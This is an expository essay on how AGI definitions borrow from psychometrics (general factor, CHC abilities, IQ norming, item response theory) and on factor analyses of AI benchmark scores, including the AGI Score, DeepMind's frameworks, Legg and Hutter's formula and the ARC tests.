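# Psychometric Assumptions in Definitions of Artificial General Intelligence

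## How intelligence tests turn answers into a score

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that could match people across the whole range of intellectual work, rather than at one task such as chess. Researchers do not agree on how to tell when a system qualifies. Several proposed definitions take their method from psychometrics, the branch of psychology that measures mental attributes by testing. They borrow the idea of a general factor behind many test results, a list of human abilities, comparison with a human population, and a single overall score. Some indices of AI capability treat benchmarks, the standard test sets developers use to compare their models, in much the same way.

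Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, remarks that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without consulting the literature on human testing, where the phrase already had a technical meaning. Psychologists use it to describe how abilities correlate, rather than how many things a person can do. That usage goes back to a study of English schoolchildren.

### Spearman's school marks

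The psychologist Charles Spearman collected examination results in classics, French, English and mathematics from a preparatory school for boys. He added a ranking of the boys' musical ability and a laboratory test of pitch discrimination, which required telling apart two nearly identical tones. In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), he calculated how strongly each measure correlated with every other.

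The correlation coefficient, r, expresses that closeness. It runs from −1 to 1. At 0 one score is no help in predicting the other, and at 1 it predicts the other perfectly. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one score that the other predicts, so a correlation of 0.5 accounts for a quarter of it. Spearman's figures were these:

| | French | English | Maths | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
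| Classics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Maths | | | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | | | | | 0.40 |

All fifteen correlations are positive. Boys who did well in Latin and Greek tended to be better at mathematics and even at hearing the difference between two tones. Spearman concluded that dissimilar intellectual activities correlate because they all draw on "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)".

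The table was based on 22 boys, all music pupils at one school. Spearman argued that chance could hardly have produced the main correlation, which was over twenty times its probable error. Even so, the boys may not have been representative of other people. Later research settled the matter in Spearman's favour, at least for the correlations. Psychologists have found them to be overwhelmingly positive across test batteries, populations and cultures, a pattern they call the positive manifold.

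### One number for many correlations

A correlation matrix is a table of the correlations between every pair of tests, with a 1 where a test is paired with itself. To summarise it, analysts usually standardise each test to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then find the weighted sum of the tests that captures the most variance between test-takers. This sum is the first principal component, and its variance equals the largest eigenvalue of the matrix. An eigenvalue of a matrix R is a number λ for which some column of weights v satisfies Rv = λv, meaning that multiplying the weights by R only scales them by λ.

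The first eigenvalue is easy to calculate by hand when all k tests correlate with one another at the same positive r. Each row of the correlation matrix then contains one 1 and k − 1 copies of r. Multiplying the matrix by a vector of equal weights of 1 therefore multiplies each weight by 1 + (k − 1)r, which is the first eigenvalue. For three tests at r = 0.8, it is 1 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.6. The three standardised tests have a total variance of 3, so the first component captures 2.6/3, or 87%, of the variance, and the other two components account for the rest.

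A correlation of 0.8 is high but realistic. Kyllonen's OECD chapter, *Taxonomy of cognitive abilities and measures for assessing artificial intelligence*, reports correlations of 0.8 to 0.9 among the mathematics, verbal, science and problem-solving scores in PISA, the OECD's international tests of school pupils. Spearman's six measures have an average correlation of 0.61, and their first eigenvalue is about 4.1 out of 6, or 68% of the variance. Krakauer puts the typical share across human test batteries at 40–60%.

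Even when k tests have nothing in common (r = 0), the first component captures 1/k of the variance, because each test contributes an equal share. This minimum is 20% with five tests and 33% with three, so a short battery makes the first component look stronger than it is.

Factor analysis is a related method designed to avoid this. It treats each score as the sum of a part that all the tests share and a part specific to that test, including error. A test's loading is the strength of its link to the shared part, or factor. If there is only one factor, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings. In the worked case, each loading would be √0.8, about 0.89, and the factor would account for 80% of the variance, compared with 87% for the component. The product rule also explains a pattern that impressed Spearman. Classics correlates more strongly than any other subject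 with nearly everything in the table, and the correlations for music and pitch are among the lowest almost throughout, which is roughly what one factor with unequal loadings would produce.

The general factor, or g, is the single statistical dimension that best summarises the correlations, and researchers often use the first principal component as a substitute for it. A general ability, by contrast, would be a real capacity in the test-taker that causes the correlations. Spearman's mathematics produces the general factor, but researchers have disputed ever since whether such an ability exists and explains it.

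### The three layers of CHC theory

One factor never accounted for all the correlations between tests. Spearman had already noticed that two Latin exam papers shared something with each other that they did not share with two French ones. In the 1930s Louis Thurstone gave a broader set of tests to a larger group of college students and found narrower clusters, among them verbal comprehension, number facility, spatial visualisation and perceptual speed. Later psychologists combined the general factor and these clusters in a hierarchy. John Carroll reanalysed 460 datasets from almost a century of research and in 1993 proposed three layers, with the general factor at the top.

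Carroll's scheme and an earlier one by Raymond Cattell and John Horn make up Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, the most widely used classification of human mental abilities. The three men never formally agreed on a joint theory. McGrew (2023), in *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, recalls that the test author Richard Woodcock brokered the name in 1999 for practical reasons, and that Horn rejected the top layer.

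The middle layer holds the broad abilities. The exact list changes with new research. Niileksela, Robbins and Hajovsky (2025), in *General Ability Level Moderates Cognitive–Achievement Relations for Mathematics*, name eight:

| Broad ability | Roughly what it covers |
|---|---|
| Comprehension–knowledge | vocabulary and general knowledge acquired from a culture |
| Fluid reasoning | solving unfamiliar problems without relying on earlier learning |
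| Working memory | holding information in mind while using it |
| Learning efficiency | storing new material so that it lasts |
| Retrieval fluency | bringing names and ideas back from memory quickly |
| Visual processing | picturing shapes and turning them around in the mind |
| Auditory processing | telling sounds apart and piecing them together |
| Processing speed | doing simple tasks fast and accurately |

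Researchers have identified more than 80 narrow abilities under these broad ones. Fluid reasoning, for instance, covers induction (finding the rule behind a series), step-by-step deduction and reasoning with quantities. Test publishers design batteries around this hierarchy. The Woodcock-Johnson IV, an American battery, calculates its overall score from seven tests, one for each broad ability it measures.

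### Why an IQ is a rank

A raw score is a count of correct answers, and 34 out of 50 could be excellent or poor depending on the questions. To make raw scores interpretable, the publisher first gives the test to a sample that represents the national population. *Test norming*, by Daniel, a scientist at the publisher Pearson, describes the usual procedure. The publisher divides the sample by age, finds the raw score at each percentile within each age group, and smooths out irregularities caused by sampling. It then converts each percentile to the score at that percentile on a normal (bell-shaped) curve.

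Intelligence test scores are conventionally scaled so that the curve has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 15. Someone who scores higher than 84% of their age group is one standard deviation above the mean and gets 115. Scoring higher than about 98% gives 130. Around 95% of people score between 70 and 130. The name "IQ", or intelligence quotient, comes from an older method that divided a child's "mental age" by the child's actual age.

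IQ scores follow a bell curve partly because test publishers choose to make them do so. Daniel explains that raw scores usually do not follow a normal curve, and that publishers of ability tests often have theoretical reasons to treat this departure as an artefact and remove it. The conversion to IQ also discards the spacing between raw scores. If the top-scoring child in the sample had answered two more questions correctly and everyone else's score had stayed the same, every percentile and IQ would be unchanged.

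An IQ is therefore a norm-referenced score, meaning that it gives a person's position within a reference population rather than an amount of anything. Neisser, Boodoo and colleagues (1996), writing as a task force of the American Psychological Association, note in *Intelligence* that a six-year-old and an eighteen-year-old can both score 100 because each is average for their age, although the older one knows far more and reasons far better. Publishers also renorm their tests from time to time to keep the average near 100, so if everyone improved by the same amount, scores on the next edition would not change.

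The method also has too few people to work with at the extremes. An IQ of 160 is four standard deviations above the mean, and a normal curve puts roughly one person in 31,600 at or above that score. The norm sample for the Woodcock-Johnson III was large for the field, with 8,818 people aged from 2 to over 90. A sample of that size has about a one in four chance of including anyone who would score that high, so such scores are calculated by extending the curve beyond the data.

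### Reliability and validity

Psychologists call the attribute that a test is meant to measure a construct. Testers cannot observe a construct such as reasoning or working memory directly, so they infer it from performance. *Defining intelligence* (Gignac and Szodorai, 2024) makes the standard distinction between reliability and validity. Reliability is the consistency of the scores. Validity concerns whether a score justifies a particular interpretation, such as that it indicates intelligence. A test must be reliable to be valid, but reliability is not enough. For example, measuring an adult's head with a tape measure gives nearly the same figure every day, but that figure is not a valid measure of vocabulary.

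Reliability is the easier of the two to quantify, since it only takes repeated measurement. Spearman found that two examination papers in the same subject correlated at 0.86 on average, and two complete examinations at 0.95, but he added that this left open whether the examinations tested the right kinds of intelligence. For the Woodcock-Johnson IV, Niileksela and colleagues report reliabilities among school-age children of 0.95 to 0.97 for the overall score and 0.80 to 0.98 for the broad abilities.

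Lowering reliability from 0.95 to 0.80 doubles the typical error in a score, which is the standard deviation times √(1 − reliability). IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15, so at 0.95 the typical error is 15 × √0.05, or 3.4 points, and the usual 95% margin is about 7 points either side of the measured score. At 0.80 the margin is about 13 points. A capability profile, which reports a separate score for each ability instead of one total, can therefore be much less precise than the total, and some of its peaks and dips may be noise.

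Unreliable scores also make correlations look weaker than they are. Spearman corrected for this by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, and he tested the correction with a shooting experiment. A man and a woman each fired several times at the same series of numbered bands on a target, and Spearman treated the bands they hit as error-prone measurements of the bands they had aimed at. The man's rounds correlated with one another at 0.74, the woman's at 0.36, and his with hers at 0.52. The formula gives 0.52/√(0.74 × 0.36), which is almost exactly 1, as it should be when both shooters aim at the same bands. The correction works well when the errors are random, but it cannot fix a test that measures the wrong thing.

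### The item response curve

Adding up correct answers treats an easy question and a hard one alike. Item response theory, the basis of much modern testing, models each question (an "item") separately. It assumes that every test-taker has a position on a latent variable, a quantity that nobody observes and that the tester infers from the pattern of answers. A common version gives the chance of a correct answer as

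P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the test-taker's position on the latent variable, usually on a scale where the population has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The item's difficulty, b, is the point on the same scale at which a test-taker has an even chance of getting the item right. The item's discrimination, a, sets how steeply the chance rises around that point, and exp is the exponential function.

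If an item has average difficulty (b = 0) and a = 1.5, a test-taker one standard deviation above the mean (θ = 1) has a 1/(1 + exp(−1.5)), or 82%, chance of success. For someone one standard deviation below the mean, the chance is 18%. If a were only 0.5, the chances would be 62% and 38%, and the item would be much less useful for distinguishing stronger test-takers from weaker ones.

Scoring uses the curve in reverse, to estimate θ from a person's answers. Suppose three items have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, all with a = 1, and someone gets the first two right and the third wrong. The probability of that result is 27% if θ is 0, 33% if θ is 0.8 and 23% if θ is 2. It is highest when θ is about 0.8, so that value becomes the estimate. Because difficulty and θ share a scale, two people can answer different questions and receive comparable scores, provided the model holds.

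*Neural Network Copulas for Generating Synthetic Test Data Preserving Psychometric Properties* lists three conditions behind that proviso: a single latent variable, θ, governs the answers; once θ is known, success on one item gives no further information about success on another; and a higher θ always means a better chance of answering correctly. The comparison also requires each item's a and b to be the same for everyone who takes the test.

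### Seven assumptions

Anyone who carries these methods over to AI systems takes on seven assumptions with them, most of which psychologists already dispute for human test-takers:

1. A general factor exists, in the sense that scores on different tests rise and fall together closely enough for one number to summarise them.
2. The general factor reflects a real ability, a cause of the correlations and not only a convenient average of them.
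3. Human abilities are the right parts list. CHC theory came out of differences between people, and a machine's strengths and weaknesses might divide up quite differently.
4. Scores mean what their labels say, so that a working-memory test measures working memory in a language model too.
5. People and machines can take the same test. An item that is hard for a person would have to be hard for a machine of equal ability.
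6. The content is culturally neutral and gives no advantage to test-takers steeped in one society's language and schooling.
7. Scores have units, so that ten points is the same amount of ability at the bottom of the scale as at the top.

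## What AGI definitions take from intelligence testing

None of the main definitions of AGI makes all seven assumptions in full, and some make hardly any. The earliest definitions did not draw on mental tests. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can replace human intelligence in almost any operation that needs it. Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, independently coined the term in 2001, and it became the title of a 2007 book by Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin. The book's definition required "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", along with the ability to learn to solve problems unknown to the system at its creation. Neither definition includes a scoring method, whereas those that borrow from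 psychometrics usually do, which is much of their appeal.

### The AGI Score

Of the AGI definitions, the one in *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) draws most heavily on intelligence testing. It requires a system to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", where versatility means breadth of skill and proficiency means depth. Kevin McGrew, who recalled how CHC theory got its name, is one of the paper's 33 authors.

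They break the definition into ten abilities, each worth 10% of an AGI Score, and 100% counts as AGI. Eight of the ten correspond roughly to the CHC broad abilities that Niileksela and colleagues name. The other two are mathematics, and reading and writing. The authors scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

| Ability (10 points each) | Some of what it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
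|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | spelling, comprehension, composition | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | arithmetic through to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | deduction, induction, planning, inferring what others believe | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | holding and altering text, sounds and images | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | retaining new facts, stories and preferences | 0 | 0 |
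| Long-term memory retrieval | producing ideas quickly, not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | interpreting and generating images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | reading, writing and reacting quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

A third of the 30-point gain came from images and sound, which GPT-4 could not process. Scores for storage, retrieval and speed did not change. The subscores are even more uneven. GPT-5 got all 4 points for transcribing speech and none for rhythm or musical judgment. In reasoning, it got full marks for deduction but 2 of 4 for induction. Both models got 4 of the 6 points for fluent retrieval and none of the 4 for avoiding hallucinations, the invented facts that language models sometimes produce.

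These results are from 2025, and the website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain for the definition lists scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. AI systems have since improved greatly on the ARC-AGI puzzles, which the paper classes under on-the-spot reasoning, so the 57% score is a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

The AGI Score gives the share of a fixed checklist that a system has completed, rather than a rank within a population, as an IQ does. "A Definition of AGI" (Hendrycks et al.) specifies tasks rather than a dataset, and it expects people to grade systems by hand with the best tests available, even if different graders arrive at different totals. The score's remaining link to the human population is its demanding standard of a "well-educated adult". According to the paper, 100% represents someone who has mastered every tested dimension, and a college degree would not be enough.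 Presumably many graduates would fall short.

The definition makes three of the borrowed assumptions. It takes its list of abilities from human abilities, applies tests designed for people to machines, and treats the results as evidence that a system has or lacks the ability each test is supposed to measure. The paper's stated aim is to find out whether AI systems have the same underlying narrow abilities as people, rather than compensating for a missing ability with a different one. It describes long context windows, which let a model take in more text at once, as such a workaround for missing long-term memory.

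Whether the definition also needs a general factor depends on which score someone wants to interpret. A score of 100% means that a system has passed everything, which would be informative even if the ten abilities were completely uncorrelated. A score of 57% is harder to interpret because many different profiles add up to it, and it summarises a system well only if abilities tend to rise together. Recognising a perfect score also doesn't require equal intervals, but the claim that 27% and 57% "quantify" progress and the remaining gap treats a point in mathematics as the same amount as a point in speed. "A Definition of AGI" warns that a system could score 90% with no long-term memory storage at all, and recommends publishing the profile alongside the total. It also concedes that other weights could be reasonable, which matters more for the total than for the threshold.

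*A Definition of AGI* (2025) compares overall intelligence to the horsepower of an engine, an image it credits to the psychologist Arthur Jensen. An engine's parts produce horsepower together, so the definition does not need a general ability that causes the others. However, the analogy does not fit the scoring well. An engine is limited by its weakest component, but the AGI Score is an arithmetic mean, as *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes, so a strong ability makes up for a weak one.

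"A Definition of AGI" acknowledges that its examples are specific to English and not culturally agnostic. One sample question asks who is president of the United States, and American history has its own entry in the knowledge battery.

### Percentiles from Google DeepMind

Two frameworks from Google DeepMind compare AI systems with humans but don't add up scores from a checklist. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues, defined five levels of performance. An "Emerging" system equals or somewhat exceeds an unskilled person. "Competent" requires at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" the 90th and "Virtuoso" the 99th, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. To be rated general rather than narrow at a given level, a system must reach that level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The paper rated ChatGPT,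 Bard and Llama 2 as Emerging AGI.

The reference population changes with the task. For writing in English, the skilled adults are those fluent and literate in the language. A median score is therefore a much higher standard for a skill that few people take up, such as playing the violin, than it would be if everyone counted. The framework also does not specify what "a wide range" includes. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, regards the ten-ability list of Hendrycks and colleagues as a replacement for that vague phrase.

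Burnell and colleagues also supply a list, but they draw it from cognitive science and neuroscience broadly rather than from CHC theory, so it includes faculties that human test batteries seldom score separately. The eight basic faculties are perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and inhibition. Two composite faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. Burnell and colleagues leave out processing speed because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but they still want evaluators to measure it.

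Evaluators would first test the AI system on tasks for each faculty, keeping the questions private so that no model could have trained on them. They would then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, the equivalent of a US high-school diploma. Finally, they would calculate the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms on each faculty. The result is a capability profile of ten percentiles, which the authors do not combine.

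This is much closer to how test publishers work than the AGI Score is. Burnell and colleagues criticise earlier proposals, including Hendrycks and colleagues', for lacking robust comparisons with human performance, but their own framework lacked the tests needed to make them, and the example profiles in their paper are hypothetical. Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced the framework in *Measuring progress toward AGI* and offered $200,000 in prizes for evaluations of the five faculties with the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

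The framework has no total score, so it does not need a general factor. It does not need equal units either, because percentiles are ranks. Correlations between faculties still affect how a good profile should be interpreted. The paper says that a system above the human median on all ten faculties matches at least half of the sample. This standard is harder to meet than it sounds, because most people are below the median on at least one faculty. If the ten faculties were uncorrelated, only one person in 1,024 (2¹⁰) would be above the median on all of them. If scores followed normal curves and every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5, one person in eleven would be. The rarity of an all-round profile therefore depends on the positive manifold, the tendency of abilities to correlate positively, in people, whether or not AI systems have one.

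The proposal holds the parts-list assumption loosely. It says that some aspects of human cognition will probably not matter for machines, and that machines will probably develop capabilities outside the taxonomy. It treats construct validity, or whether a test isolates the faculty it names, as a source of uncertainty for evaluators to quantify. It does not settle which population the adult sample should come from, so a system's percentile could depend on the country where evaluators recruit.

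### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

Long before he co-wrote either DeepMind framework, Legg worked on a definition with no people in it. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), he and Marcus Hutter collected informal definitions from psychologists and others and extracted a common idea, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then wrote it as a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

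Here π (pi) is the agent, meaning whatever chooses the actions. Each μ (mu) is an environment, a computable world that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale where the maximum is 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that could simulate it. Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

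The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simpler environments more weight. An environment that takes 3 bits to describe has a weight of 1/8, and one that takes 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024. An agent that collects the full reward in the first environment and nothing in the second gets 0.125 from the pair, while an agent that does the reverse gets about 0.001.

Legg and Hutter's formula produces a single number without assuming that performance in different environments correlates, because it defines intelligence as the weighted sum itself, not as something the sum estimates. It has no list of human abilities, no human norms and no cultural content. However, rewards in different environments must share a scale before they can be added, and Legg and Hutter stipulate that they do.

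Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, since no program can find K(μ) for every environment. The weights also depend on the choice of reference machine, roughly the programming language, because that choice changes the length of the shortest program. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that an unfortunate choice of machine can give even Hutter's theoretically ideal agent a score close to the minimum. Although the definition leaves people out, someone still has to decide what counts, and the equal weights of the AGI Score at least make that decision easy to see.

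### Chollet's learning efficiency and the ARC tests

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. He argued against measuring intelligence by skill, because developers can get a system to almost any level of skill at a given task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. Roughly, his formula divides the amount of generalisation a task required by the sum of the system's prior knowledge and experience, then averages the result over a range of tasks. If two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same strength at chess, one after a thousand games and the other after ten million, the first counts as more intelligent.

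According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Chollet still argues that the "general" in AGI means being able to solve any new task independently, not being trained on a wide range of tasks. A checklist of ten abilities could not establish that a system can do this. His definition treats intelligence as a real capacity that produces skills. This is close to what psychologists mean by general ability, although his definition does not explain why human test scores correlate. It also requires knowledge, experience and difficulty to be quantities that can be added and divided.

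The test that Chollet built around the definition borrows more from intelligence testing than the definition itself does. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, consists of coloured-grid puzzles in which the test-taker infers a rule from a few examples, somewhat like the matrix puzzles in human intelligence tests. The puzzles rely only on knowledge that developmental psychologists think children acquire very early, such as counting and the persistence of objects, so language and schooling should not help. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes the original benchmark as a test of "general fluid intelligence", a label taken directly from human testing.

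AI systems have improved quickly at the puzzles. The winning entry in the 2025 competition on ARC-AGI-2, the second version, scored 24.03%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). In December 2026 the winner scored 91.25%, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize.

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, puts the test-taker in an unfamiliar game without stating its rules or goal. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that in spring 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. Faisal writes that by December Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 81.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the game. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a harness that preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next. Burnell and colleagues had anticipated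 this problem. If evaluators test whole systems, the intelligence they attribute to a model depends on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI-3 tests, recruited about 500 members of the public without selecting them for puzzle-solving ability. It set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among the players who completed it. This median excludes people who gave up, so it is probably a tougher standard than the typical participant would set. With the more helpful harness, GPT-6 Astra still used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

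ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can", and does not consider Astra to have met that definition. The games are small, deterministic and closed-ended, and the organisation said at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. This seems right. Inferring efficient learning of any skill from efficient learning in these games requires a general factor, meaning that the two go together across AI systems. ARC Prize handles this problem by building a new test whenever AI systems master the last one. Faisal reports that it plans to release ARC-AGI-4, which concerns the invention of new ideas, in early 2027.

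### Economic definitions

OpenAI's charter, published in 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition compares machines with people on the results of their work, without inferring an ability behind the results. An accountant and a program can prepare the same tax return by different means, and the difference does not matter under the definition. Applying the definition raises two problems that factor analysis would not help solve. Someone has to decide whether "most" refers to hours, wages or occupations, and the list of valuable work changes as machines make some of it cheap.

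A more extreme version drops the human comparison. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly treated AGI, in their dealings with each other, as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues object that narrow technologies such as the iPhone earn billions without being generally intelligent. The objection is sound if AGI is meant to describe a kind of mind, but weaker if the parties only want to know when a product has become enormously valuable. A system could have either general intelligence or great economic value without the other. Hendrycks and colleagues say their score does not directly predict automation, and a system that forgets every conversation could still be very profitable.

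### Definitions against assumptions

Because of these differences, each criticism applies to only some of the definitions. Evidence that AI abilities do not rise and fall together would undermine an AGI Score of 57%, but would not make a DeepMind profile less informative. If a question that is hard for people measures something else in a machine, that weakens the DeepMind profile, the AGI Score and the ARC comparisons, but does not affect Legg and Hutter's formula or a profit target. A definition and its own test can also make different assumptions, so Chollet's work has two rows below. "Partly" means that the assumption matters only for some uses of the definition, or that the source states it with an explicit reservation or leaves it open.

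| Definition | One general factor | Factor is a real ability | Human parts list | Labels are accurate | Same test for people and machines | Culturally neutral | Scores have units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Burnell and colleagues | No | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Morris and colleagues | Partly | No | No | No | Yes | Partly | No |
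| Legg and Hutter | No | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Chollet's definition | No | Partly | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| ARC-AGI tests | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| OpenAI's charter | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| $100 billion in profit | No | No | No | No | No | No | Yes (dollars) |

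## The general factor in benchmark scores

A total such as the AGI Score adds up abilities that do not necessarily rise together in machines. Chess programs have beaten the best human players since the late 1990s but cannot read a sentence. To find out whether modern AI systems show a positive manifold, researchers treat each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. They get the data from leaderboards, which list many models' scores on the same benchmarks.

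### One factor on most leaderboards

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) used scores downloaded in March 2024 from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The study chose 12 tests to represent four CHC abilities: fluid reasoning, mathematical knowledge, specialised knowledge, and reading and writing. Across 591 language models, every correlation between tests was positive, and the average was 0.73. The paper gives the usual average for people as 0.45 to 0.50. The general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, compared with 40–50% in human samples.

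Test scores correlate more strongly across models than across people partly because the AI tests are more reliable. The AI tests often had hundreds of questions, and their median reliability was 0.97, against 0.88 for the subtests of a standard adult intelligence battery. However, Spearman's correction for unreliability raises a human correlation of 0.475 only to about 0.54. The narrowness of the AI tests probably matters more. Nine of the 12 came from one benchmark, MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exam questions, and none tested spatial ability, memory or speed.

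The four CHC abilities did not appear as separate factors. A model with all four beneath a general factor produced negative variances, which are impossible, and a single-factor model fitted the data poorly. Ilić and Gignac settled on a model with a general factor, a smaller factor for knowledge and reading, and three extra links between pairs of similar tests. The 66% therefore comes from a model they adjusted after seeing the data. They also ran a parallel analysis, which kept one factor. This method keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than random data of the same size would usually produce.

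A more varied set of benchmarks produced a similar result. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks, including graduate-level science, competition mathematics, programming and work in a computer terminal. Parallel analysis again kept one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance. The lowest loading was 0.77, for Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions.

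The research group Epoch AI compared how benchmarks rank AI models, which avoids assuming a linear relationship between their scores. The median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, although Epoch AI's description of its method counts 15. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for those in different categories. Some pairs had as few as five models in common, so the correlations for individual pairs are rough. Epoch AI cites this agreement to justify combining benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

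### Three factors and "Claudiness"

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) reached a different conclusion in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, three years before the DeepMind framework. They analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and reported that capabilities "are not monolithic". They found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word of ordinary text) and reasoning, accounting for 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance respectively.

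Those percentages are not comparable with the 66% or 75% above because Burnell and colleagues rotated the factors, which redistributes the variance among them to make each easier to interpret, and allowed them to correlate. The comprehension and reasoning factors correlated at 0.51. The average correlation between the 27 tasks was 0.56, so by the eigenvalue formula a first component must capture at least (1 + 26 × 0.56)/27, or 58%, of the variance. The same data therefore contain a strong general factor and three narrower ones, much as human test batteries do.

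The three-factor model also fitted poorly, as Burnell and colleagues acknowledged, and 29 language models are a small sample for 27 tasks. Instruction tuning, extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, plausibly explains the language-modelling factor. Only some of the models had undergone it, and those tended to be better at reasoning (r = 0.44) and worse at predicting raw text (r = −0.50). This factor would be unlikely to show up in data from a leaderboard that lists only tuned models or leaves out raw text prediction.

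Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* also found a second component, in the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The first component captured only about half the variance, and all its weights were positive. The second was borderline in a parallel analysis. Models that scored high on it tended to be good at office tasks and operating a computer, but weak at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which gave the component its name, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

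Many models lacked scores on some benchmarks, so Epoch AI filled the gaps using the scores of the five most similar models. This probably strengthened whatever pattern the models already shared. The first component still explained only half of the variance, which suggests that a broad mix of benchmarks, including games, video and computer use, weakens the general factor considerably.

### Krakauer's rise and fall

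Krakauer asked whether the general factor changes as AI develops. He collected published scores for 39 models released from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks, but 58% of the possible scores were missing. Only 19 models had results on all five of his core benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K (school mathematics problems), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). The first component accounted for 90% of the variance in these scores.

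Newer models tend to score higher on every benchmark, which would produce positive correlations even if the abilities tested had little else in common. Krakauer therefore fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date and analysed how far each model stood above or below the line. Release date explained 47–72% of the variance, depending on the benchmark. With the trend removed, all ten correlations were still positive, averaging 0.71, and the first component still captured 77% of the variance.

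He then divided the models into four periods and repeated the analysis within each, leaving out GPQA Diamond:

| Period | Models | First component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 – February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 – March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April – September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 – 2025 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer links the fall from 92% to 64% to the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and suggests that a second factor was emerging. Four models are too few to support this. If four models took four unrelated tests, the first component would still explain about 60% of the variance on average, because of chance correlations. One of the figures behind the second factor is also wrong. Krakauer gives the last period a second eigenvalue of 1.88, but the first is 64% of 4, or 2.56, and the two would add up to more than 4, the total for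 all the eigenvalues. A comparison with his appendix shows that the second eigenvalues for the other periods are too large by a factor of n/(n − 1), where n is the number of models. The same correction reduces 1.88 to 1.41.

His permutation test, a parallel analysis that shuffles the real scores, does not confirm a second factor in any of the seven datasets he tried. He could not run it on the last period, and he describes the second factor there as suggestive. When he added models one by one in order of release, without removing older ones, the first component stayed above 90%.

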